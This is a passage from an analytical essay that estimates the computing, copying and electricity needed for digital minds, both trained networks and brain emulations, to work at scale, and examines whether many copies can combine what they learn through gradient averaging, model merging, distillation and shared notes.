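Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the human brain at tasks, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He stressed that these calculations were rough and that neuroscientists have no consensus on them. By his central estimate, sufficient hardware already existed in 2020, although no AI that year was close to human level. A $10,000 chip could then do about 10^14 operations a second, and the $1 billion Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10^17.

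Carlsmith anticipated that the right software might be very hard to create. Creating a neural network means training it, which takes far more computing than running it. ResNet-152, a network that recognises images, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Memory can also run out before processing power does. One researcher who simulated a brain couldn't store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to recompute the wiring at every time step.

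Training a network with as much computing as a brain uses in a lifetime of learning doesn't guarantee that the network will match the brain. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second for 30 years would perform about 10^24 operations. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and PaLM was nowhere near human level across the full range of human tasks. A baby's brain begins with structure that evolution supplied, and a network has to get the equivalent from its designers or its data. So although computing estimates can show that hardware is no longer the obstacle, they can't show that anyone has found the right way to use it.

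### What critics say networks lack

Bengio conceded in 2023 that AI systems were still missing fundamental pieces. They had become good at fast, intuitive responses but were weak at deliberate reasoning, at modelling the world and its causes, and at judging how uncertain they should be. He also accepted that researchers who overcome one obstacle often find another, but he argued that the known gaps might close within a few years and that nobody could be sure further obstacles existed.

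Other critics point to how much data networks need. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself during training. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so the program needed roughly 45 times as many. The gap is much wider for language. A child may have heard 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on more than ten trillion.

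But AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became stronger than any human player. An inefficient learner can still reach a high level if it has enough data, and a computer can play or read far more than a person can. The objection about inefficient learning is therefore strongest for work that comes with few examples. A new employee learns how a particular office works from a few weeks of corrections, many of which nobody writes down. Whether networks can keep learning like this after deployment is part of step 4.

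Reliability is a separate problem. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that even a small error rate makes language models fail at long tasks. If each action has a probability e of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of getting through n actions is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, an agent would complete a 500-action task less than 1% of the time. The formula is right, but applying it this way assumes that the agent can't notice and undo its mistakes. People make far more than one mistake in 500 actions and still finish their work.

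The last objection is that networks are uneven, performing very well at one task and poorly at another that people find easier. Shulman and Bostrom expected this in 2012. Because software was already superhuman in many fields, they thought uniformly human-level performance was unlikely, except perhaps through close emulation of human brains. By the definition in step 2, a network reaches human level only when its weakest important ability does, and by then it may be far better than people at everything else.

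### What AI could do by late 2026

The claim that networks can't reason has fared worst. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers maps at least one line into itself, which helps mathematicians break the transformation into simpler parts. The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude showed that it doesn't by building a transformation that maps no smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the single point zero.

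Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal proof passes three proof checkers. It also confirms that the proof covers Hilbert spaces, not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

Nine days earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved another old problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one, without using randomness, in time proportional to the size of the network. The previous best algorithm took longer by a factor that grows with the size of the network, but so slowly that it never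 exceeds about four in practice, so the advance is theoretical. It was still a hard problem, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife Dana spent about two years on it. Khanna, Putterman and Song say that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they then checked and simplified the work.

On the same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Two companies' systems proved it with techniques that Aaronson thinks look similar, so the ability doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

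Progress has also been fast enough to make lists of AI's limits unreliable. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's attempt in August to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Claude failed, though it made progress on a related question. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic solved the Riemann hypothesis in November with Claude's help.

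These results go well beyond what an average human can do and what the best mathematicians had managed. They are hard to explain as recall because nobody had written down the answers. Critics can still say that networks need too much data, but they can't say that this stops networks from having original ideas.

The results are weaker evidence about reliability, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. Over 500 attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a proof checker will pick out the success. A manager who asked the same system for 500 business plans would have no such checker and might never find the good ones. Companies also have more reason to announce successes than failures, so the public record shows what AI can do at its best but not how often it does it. The successes are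 still real, since a system with no chance of finding the idea would fail however many times it tried.

Writing software is closer to ordinary work. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task can involve hundreds of actions, so the agents must be correcting many of their own errors, and LeCun's formula leaves out this correction.

But an employer may need an agent to succeed more reliably than "often." Suppose an agent completes half of its eight-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail at any moment. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. A real agent's failures won't be spread so evenly, but the example shows how an AI can be impressive at day-long tasks and still need a person to check its work. Software also comes with tests that the agent can use to check whether a change worked. Teaching a class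 or settling a dispute between colleagues has no such tests, and nobody can infer human-level ability at those jobs from success with theorems and code.

Step 2 is therefore close to complete for reasoning that a computer can check. For other mental work, it looks likely but is unproved.

### Which will come first

Trained networks will almost certainly reach human level before anyone emulates a human brain. In 2023 Bengio was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, after Bengio's range ends, and his cautious date is around the end of the century. Networks are also further along today. They are settling famous open problems, while researchers have densely mapped only 0.2% of a mouse's brain.

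This makes most objections about scanning irrelevant to the argument as a whole, because training a network doesn't involve scanning a brain.

If the digital mind is a trained network, defenders also can't assume that it learns from a few corrections, recognizes the limits of its knowledge and abilities, or has common sense merely because people do. They have to show each of these from the network's own performance. And they can't count on emulation to supply whatever networks turn out to lack, at least for several decades.

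Emulation might still come first if something other than technical difficulty held networks back, such as a government ban on training more capable networks that left neuroscience alone. The cost of scanning a brain would then matter again.

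## Counting how many copies could run, and how fast

Once step 2 has produced a digital mind, copying it is easy. Training a very intelligent machine costs a lot. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that training the next one costs very little, because the contents of the first machine's memory can be copied directly into the second. Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download, has about 500 gigabytes of weights, which a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could copy in about 40 seconds.

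But a stored copy does nothing until it has chips to run on, and it occupies them for as long as it works. The number that can run at once is roughly:

copies = available computing ÷ (computing per copy at human speed × speed)

By this formula, a computer that can run 1,000 copies at human speed could instead run 100 at ten times human speed. Memory also limits the number of copies, to total memory divided by the memory each copy needs. The smaller of the two limits determines how many copies can run.

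### Emulations in one data centre

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is one of the two largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Colossus 2* (2026) that it has roughly 440,000 chips and can perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The table divides that figure by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power an emulation would need, across the range of detail that most experts at their workshop thought necessary.

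| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Copies, using the 8-bit figure | Copies, at speeds brain models reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2,200 | 75 |
| Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10^22 | One, 4.5 times slower than life | One, 134 times slower |
| Those plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | One, 4,500 times slower | One, 134,000 times slower |

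The last column is more realistic. Chips reach their 8-bit speeds by multiplying large tables of numbers, which trained networks need but brain models can't use. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the useful speed of an H100, a common AI chip, at 67 trillion operations a second, about 30 times below its 8-bit speed. The column assumes the same ratio for Colossus 2's newer chips. In the bottom row, one day of the emulation's life would take 367 years.

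Most neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second, so programmers could save a lot of arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This and other savings lower the memo's estimate for a fairly detailed model to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, no more than the figure in the top row.

Memory then becomes the limit. The memo puts the state of one emulation at 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes. Colossus 2's chips have about 115,000 terabytes of memory in total, enough for 23 to 38 emulations. By the memo's central estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

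So today's hardware could not run emulations in the numbers that step 3 needs. But computers will probably have at least 20 years to improve before anyone emulates a human brain. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. We can't assume that trend will last 20 years, but a much slower one would still allow thousands of copies at the top row's level of detail. At the bottom row's level, even a millionfold improvement would allow only seven or eight copies.

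### Trained networks in the same data centre

An agent is a running model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that one of its GB300 chips can run 57.5 coding agents at once on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model, each writing about 30 tokens a second. That is roughly nine times as fast as a person talks.

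If every chip in Colossus 2 did as well, the site could run about 25 million agents. This estimate is slightly too high, because a quarter of the chips are an older type with less memory. NVIDIA also gives a figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, but this counts only the power the AI chips draw. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which describes the benchmark behind both figures, explains that the power used by other processors, networking and cooling is left out. Multiplying the figure by the full power of a 946-megawatt site gives 58 million agents, which is therefore too high.

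The same building can run so many more agents than emulations partly because agents share their weights. The chips read each weight from memory once and use it for hundreds of agents at the same time. Each agent needs its own memory only for its context, the text it is working with. Emulations couldn't share this way for long, because each one's synapses would change as it learned.

Contexts still take up a lot of memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on two chips, one with 50% more memory than the other. The larger chip could hold about twice as much context, because the weights take up the same space on both, leaving the extra memory for context. The median request to DeepSeek's model contained 88,000 tokens, while NVIDIA's figures come from requests averaging 27,000.

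Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest NVIDIA chips could together generate 6 billion tokens a second with contexts of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with contexts of 128,000. A similar twelvefold drop would leave Colossus 2 with about 2 million agents. The real drop is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that the model processes the whole context from scratch for each request, while real agents reuse most of that computation.

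### From agents to workers

Converting the number of agents into an equivalent number of human workers takes two more assumptions. The first is how much each agent writes. An agent that writes for 12 hours a day and spends the other 12 waiting for its tools or for the model to respond would produce about 1.3 million tokens a day.

The second is how many tokens it would take to do a person's daily work, which nobody knows. According to Epoch AI's article, Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day on average, and some of Apple's engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. Those people were also doing work themselves, so replacing them could take more tokens.

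| Tokens needed for one human working day | Workers, from 25 million agents with short contexts | Workers, from 2 million agents with long contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 million | 2.7 million |
| 5 million | 6.6 million | 550,000 |
| 25 million | 1.3 million | 110,000 |

The largest number in the table is 300 times the smallest, so anyone who quotes a single figure should also state the assumptions behind it. All six figures also assume that the model can do the work. A human-level model might be much bigger than DeepSeek's, and if it needed ten times as much computing and memory, every entry would fall by a factor of ten. Even then, the smallest would be 11,000 workers from one building.

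### When copying would stop

Chips that could run copies won't necessarily do so, because someone has to pay for them. In his analysis of an economy of emulations, Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who is happy for another copy of herself to exist if it can earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan and still earn more than the minimum. She therefore keeps making copies until wages fall to her minimum. Even if only a few uploads reason this way, a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

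Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training a worker divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Dividing the training cost favours copying a few minds many times. Training that costs $1 billion adds $1 million per copy if there are 1,000 copies, but only $1,000 per copy if there are a million.

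With current hardware, this process would not start for emulations. The memo estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per hour of the emulation's own time if it ran at five times human speed. A senior human professional costs about $200 an hour, so the hardware would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper before an employer saved money by using an emulation.

Whether a trained network would cost less than a human worker depends on the table's assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Spread over four years, and leaving out electricity and staff, that is about $270 a year per worker in the table's most favourable case and $82,000 in its least favourable. The lower figure is below almost any human wage, while the higher one is an ordinary professional salary. Networks don't have to be paid a wage, so an owner would keep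 adding copies until the next one earned less than its hardware cost.

Human wages need not fall at first. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers first take the few jobs where they have the biggest advantage, and wages rise because the machines make people's remaining work more productive. Wages can fall later, once computers do most jobs.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. If so, Hanson's predictions about how emulations would live are unreliable, because they are based on how typical people behave. But such workers would presumably accept lower wages, so employers would make more copies of them.

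### Running faster instead

Solomonoff and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers running on computers would speed up their own improvement. In Solomonoff's model, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The artificial part of the community grows with spending R, so dc/dt = Rx. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A is set so that a community of constant size 1 doubles x every four years.

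Each equation's result is an input to the other, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If the first year's spending would buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c does so in about 11 years. Solomonoff said such an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time, if computing kept getting cheaper.

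In a simpler version from 1996, which Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers run on those computers, each doubling also doubles their speed. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and this infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers says that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps far above human speed. He also says that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

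Manufacturing would slow the process long before physics did. Suppose that each two-year cycle consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of building and testing chips, and that faster thinking shortens only the first part. The first four doublings would then take 24, 15, 10.5 and about 8 months. After four years the researchers would be running at four times their original speed, rather than infinitely fast. Progress would still be very fast by today's standards, but every doubling would take more than six months.

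In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much faster Intel's engineers would improve chips if they had computers from ten years in the future. The engineers would not think any faster, so the answer is a poor guide to how quickly researchers who run on the chips would improve them. But it is right to ask how much of the work depends on computing speed.

Fast copies would also depend on slower people and processes. Hanson expected most of an upload's early colleagues to be ordinary humans and most physical processes to suit human speeds, so extra speed might not be worth the cost of the hardware. He also thought people learn most jobs mainly by working alongside others, and a fast upload couldn't speed that up. Extra speed would be more worthwhile once whole communities of uploads ran at the same faster rate.

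Running fewer copies also can't speed up each one as much as the formula implies. An emulation has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all its chips must finish one step before any starts the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to take 10 microseconds, but by the memo's estimate the arithmetic alone takes 11. The memo's estimated maximum is therefore about five times human speed.

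Trained networks already write faster than people, but running fewer copies doesn't make each one much faster. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a 72-chip rack, cutting the number of users from 870 to 87 speeds up each user's output by only about 40%, because the chips still have to read all the weights for every token.

### Growth and electricity

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the number of agents the world's chips can run had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Epoch AI expects growth in the number of agents to slow. If it continued at the same rate, a world with enough chips to run 1 million agents would have enough for 21 million two years later, as long as the model and context length stayed the same.

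However, Epoch AI's May article found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year. The formula's "available computing" is only the computing its owner is willing to divert from paying customers, which could be a small fraction of the total.

Electricity also limits the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares Colossus 2's 946 megawatts with the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego uses on average. Divided among 25 million agents, Colossus 2's power comes to 37 watts each, about twice what a human brain uses. An agent with a long context would need about 450 watts, and an emulation would need at least 25 megawatts.

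Bostrom's example of a billion copies would therefore need 37 gigawatts with short contexts and about 450 with long ones, not counting cooling. The second figure is close to average US electricity consumption. Millions of agents can run on the power that data centres already have, but a billion would need either far more efficient chips or many years of building power stations.

### From a running copy to a useful worker

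The benchmark behind the 25 million figure measures how fast agents can write, not whether they finish anything useful. It also uses simulated tools that typically respond in about a second, whereas a real agent may wait an hour for a test to run or a day for a colleague to answer. A waiting agent ties up fairly little hardware, because the system can move its context to slower memory and run another agent in its place. But the task still takes at least as long as the wait, however many copies are running.

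People may run out of time to check agents' work before they run out of chips. If each of 25 million agents needed one minute of human checking a day, this would take about 52,000 people working eight-hour days. Agents could take over some of this checking, mainly for proofs and software.

A useful worker also learns on the job. An agent can keep notes in its context, but those notes take up the memory that limits how many agents can run. If it learned by changing its weights instead, it could no longer share them with the other agents. Each copy of Kimi K2.6 would need its own 500 gigabytes, and Colossus 2 would have room for at most 230,000 copies, about a hundredth of the 25 million. Storing only each copy's changes to the weights would take much less space if those changes were small.

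## Checking whether the copies' learning can be combined

If each of a million copies learns something different, the group gains little until the lessons spread. People spread lessons by talking and writing, which is slow. According to step 4, digital minds can spread them much faster by combining the changes that learning makes inside each copy.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the best-known case that copies can combine their learning in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* A digital network gives the same results on any suitable machine, so thousands of identical copies can each train on different data. Each copy computes a change to its weights, and then all the copies apply the average change. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange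 about a trillion bits when they do this. Bengio, who cites Hinton's argument, says people can exchange only a few bits a second through language. At five bits a second, a trillion bits would take more than 6,000 years.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage. A 100,000-word book contains about five million bits of text, so a copy can't learn more than that from it, however many numbers it sends to the others. Sending them the book would take far less bandwidth than sending those numbers. Averaging saves the work of learning, because the other copies benefit from the book without reading it. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says that averaging makes copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". That may be true of the size of the messages, but message size doesn't measure how much the receiving copy learns.

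But pooled learning does work, and large language models already depend on it. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 57,000 years to read the ten trillion tokens that such a model trains on. Developers train the model in months by dividing the text among many copies of it and combining what they learn.

### Knowledge tied to one machine

Hinton contrasts digital networks with "mortal computation". An analogue chip could store each weight as a physical property, such as how well a component conducts electricity, and use very little power. But no two chips would be exactly alike, and a network trained on one would come to rely on that chip's quirks. Its weights wouldn't work properly on another chip, so its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed, as a person's is at death. A newer machine could learn only by imitating the older one's outputs, which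 Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

In step 3, electricity limits the number of copies. Analogue chips might greatly reduce the electricity each copy needs, but they might also remove the easiest way to combine what the copies learn. Engineers might find ways to read out the weights and correct for differences between chips, but defenders of the argument can't assume both the low power use of analogue hardware and the easy sharing of digital hardware.

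An emulated brain would not be mortal in this sense, because it would run on a digital computer and people could copy its state exactly. But combining two states is much harder than copying one.

### Many copies as one learner

Each training step adjusts the network's weights using a batch of examples. The loss is the network's error on the batch, and the gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

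Suppose N copies have the same weights and each studies b different examples. Let g(i, j) be the gradient that copy i calculates from its example j. Each copy averages its own b gradients, and then the group averages the results:

(1/N) × Σᵢ [(1/b) × Σⱼ g(i, j)] = (1/Nb) × Σᵢ Σⱼ g(i, j)

The right-hand side equals the gradient that one network would compute from a batch of Nb examples. Every copy then makes the same change to its weights, so the copies are still identical when the next step begins. N synchronised copies are therefore equivalent to one learner with a batch N times as large, and they cannot specialise in different things because they all share the same weights.

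A larger batch helps because a gradient calculated from a few examples is noisy. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much it helps:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_noise/B)

Here B is the batch size, and B_noise is roughly the batch size at which the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. The number of examples used is the number of steps times B, which equals the minimum number of examples × (1 + B/B_noise).

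| Batch size | Steps (minimum = 1) | Examples used (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_noise | 11 | 1.1 |
| B_noise | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × B_noise | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × B_noise | 1.01 | 101 |

From the first row to the second, the number of copies rises tenfold and the number of steps falls by 82%. Another tenfold increase in copies cuts the steps by 45%. The next cuts them by only 8% and raises the number of examples needed about ninefold. After that, even a billion more copies would reduce the steps by less than 1%.

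Very large batches also dilute unusual lessons. In the same theory, the best size for each update stops growing once the batch is much larger than B_noise, so adding more examples shrinks each one's share of the update. In a batch of 100 × B_noise, one example moves the weights only about 1% as far as it would in a small batch. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's scenario, in which every copy knows what any of them learned in the past hour. Averaging works well for lessons that many copies encounter, but a fact that one copy came across once would barely change the weights.

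### How many copies are worth averaging

The useful batch size varies greatly between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues cite batches of tens of thousands of examples for recognising images and millions for agents learning to play the video game Dota 2. They expected B_noise to be larger in complex tasks where it is hard to tell which action led to success. This supports step 4, because most jobs have that difficulty, so more copies could usefully learn from them together.

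Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly for language models in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that didn't make the loss worse. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly as training progressed, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Results were similar for models with one billion and seven billion weights. Estimates based on gradient noise were too low by several orders of magnitude, so the theory is a poor guide to the exact limit.

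*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the predicted curve for the trade-off between steps and examples fits language-model training well, except at very small batch sizes. It also found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. In an earlier study it cites, the critical batch size grew as the data to the power 0.47, so 100 times as much data would raise it about ninefold.

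At 30 tokens a second each, the 25 million agents that might run in Colossus 2 would write 3.75 billion tokens in five seconds. If they updated their weights every five seconds, each batch would be more than 200 times OLMo's critical size. About 110,000 agents could fill a batch of the critical size, and the rest would speed up learning very little. The real limit could be much higher, because OLMo was learning to predict ordinary text, and feedback from varied jobs is probably noisier.

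### Networks that learned separately

Copies that average their gradients at every step stay identical. But averaging the weights of two networks after they have trained separately can produce a useless network, even when both originals perform perfectly.

A small example shows why. The function relu(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Network A has two hidden units, which calculate relu(x) and relu(−x), and it outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. Network B is the same except that its hidden units are in the opposite order.

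| Network | Weights into the two units | Weights out of the two units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Reordering a network's units doesn't change what the network does, but averaging combines weights by position. Networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with their units in the same order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a common image-recognition network has about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings.

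Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, find the highest loss on the way, and subtract the average loss of the two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two networks trained on small images by reordering the units of one to match the other. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of images, they reduced the barrier but did not eliminate it.

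Language models are harder to align with each other because their internal signals can be rotated and rescaled, as well as reordered, without affecting the output. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used training to find transformations that align two such models. For two Pythia models with a billion weights each, the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23. This means that the merged model typically gives the correct next token about 80% of the probability that the originals give it, up from about 1%. But the barrier was much higher for a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, and the method needs two models with compatible designs.

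A low barrier shows that merging did little harm, but not that the merged model retains what both originals learned. Ainsworth and colleagues came closer to testing this by merging networks trained on different sets of images. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original but was not more accurate.

One method of merging many networks aligns each one with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Merging a million networks this way would take 20 rounds, and any damage could accumulate with each round.

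### Copies from a common start

Copies of one digital mind avoid much of this problem because their units begin in the same order. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that continue training from a common starting point have much lower barriers between them than models trained independently. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) finds that straight-line merging typically works only if the models shared an early period of training or their weights are realigned.

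The advantage shrinks the longer the copies train separately. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overtrained models. Those models used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact set of adjustments to them. LoRA would also ease the memory problem in step 3.

Copies that start out identical can still fail to combine what they learn. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. Job 1 requires a + b = 2, and job 2 requires b = 3. The network starts with a = 1 and b = 1, so it can do job 1. One copy continues with job 1 and doesn't change. Another trains on job 2, which changes only b, from 1 to 3. It can now do job 2 but no longer job 1, because a + b is 4 instead of 2.

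Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network could have done both jobs with a = −1 and b = 3, but training on job 2 alone left a unchanged. Averaging the two copies makes things worse, because the result, a = 1 and b = 2, is wrong for both jobs. If the copies had instead averaged their gradients at every step, they would have reached a = −1 and b = 3, as one network would if trained on both jobs together.

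### Synchronising less often

Combining gradients at every step requires very fast connections between machines. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each learner train alone for many steps before the system combines their changes. If they train alone for 500 steps, they communicate 500 times less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that the system treats the average change as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries over some of the previous updates. This produces much better models than the simple weight averaging Hinton describes.

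Decoupled DiLoCo also lets learners train without waiting for one another. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed about every 13 seconds. A system divided into 16 learners did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single tightly linked system that could drop its failed parts. The Google team reports that the resulting models performed about as well as those trained in the usual way. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

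Other recent methods reduce communication further. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between synchronisations and needs 27% fewer of them than DiLoCo when training a model from scratch. *LoRDO* (2026) combines infrequent synchronisation with compressed updates, cutting communication about tenfold for models with 125 million and 720 million weights. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require all learners to agree exactly after each round. These results also suggest that most of the trillion bits in Hinton's comparison are unnecessary.

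In such experiments, the learners usually study different parts of one large dataset. Copies working as lawyers, nurses and programmers would have much less in common.

Federated learning is a closer comparison. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how each phone or other device calculates an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server. This keeps the data private, and companies already use the method in products. Bengio cites federated learning as evidence that an AI could pool the experience of its copies. But when the data differ between places or change over time, forgetting becomes a problem again, and the paper describes work on preventing it as recent.

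There are three main ways to reduce forgetting. A network can keep training on old examples, which would lead to the right answer in the two-weight example. It can avoid large changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or it can reserve separate weights for each task. All three need extra memory or computing. Someone also has to keep testing the old skills, since a lost skill may go unnoticed until the copy next needs it.

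### Sharing through outputs and notes

Copies can also share what they learn without combining weights. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, including the probability the teacher assigns to each wrong answer. The two networks can have different designs.

Distillation can combine several teachers. In 2015 Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained ten speech-recognition networks and distilled them into one. A single network trained normally classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten networks together and 60.8% for the distilled network. The distilled network kept most of the improvement and needed a tenth of the computation to run.

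However, the student has to do its own learning, which averaging was supposed to avoid. It also learns only what the training questions bring out. If one teacher has found a rare fault in a machine and none of the training questions are about that machine, the student won't learn about the fault.

Written notes suit this kind of rare fact better. One agent can record the fault in a shared file, and any other agent can read it immediately without changing its weights or having the fact diluted by a million irrelevant experiences. People can read and correct the notes too. But a false note can mislead every agent that relies on it, and practical skills are hard to put into words.

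There would also be far too many notes to read. If a million copies each wrote 100 tokens an hour, they would produce 100 million tokens an hour. A context of 128,000 tokens could hold about 0.1% of one hour's output, so the copies would need a reliable way to find the notes that matter. In this respect they would look more like a large company than one mind. Soltoggio and colleagues raise the same difficulty about choosing what to share among thousands or millions of agents.

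### What deployed systems do

Networks already pool experience before release. The Dota agents, for example, learned from tens of thousands of games played in parallel. After release, developers usually freeze the weights. General-purpose models were still released as numbered versions in late 2026. The agents in step 3 are cheap to run because they all use the same fixed weights.

A developer can train the next version on records of agents' work, so that the lessons eventually reach every copy. But that usually takes weeks or months, compared with an hour in Bostrom's example. An agent that keeps notes on one project improves only at that project, and other agents don't benefit unless they can read the notes.

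Some narrower systems have learned much faster. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. The company could release an updated version and collect the data for the next update within about two hours. This shows that frequent pooled learning from real work is possible, but the model did only one task and got clear feedback on each suggestion, which many jobs don't provide.

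Even if the technical problems were solved, companies would have reasons to be careful. A law firm won't want an agent to carry what it learned from one client into its work for another. Someone could also feed bad lessons to one copy to affect the rest. Hourly updates would leave developers very little time to test each new set of weights before millions of agents used it.

Step 4 is therefore well supported for networks that train together on similar work. Nobody has shown that millions of agents doing different jobs can all quickly absorb whatever any one of them learns.

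### Merging emulated minds

Combining what emulated brains have learned is harder. Two people's brains don't have matching neurons, so it isn't obvious which synapses to average together. Copies of the same emulation would match at first, but brains learn partly by growing new synapses and losing old ones, so the copies' wiring would gradually diverge.

Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1. In one copy, learning to recognise the smell of coffee raises the strength of a synapse from 0 to 1. In another copy, learning to recognise smoke does the same to a different synapse on the same neuron. Averaging the copies leaves both synapses at 0.5, so neither smell makes the neuron fire. Adding the two changes would work here, but if both copies had learned about coffee, adding would make that synapse twice as strong as it should be.

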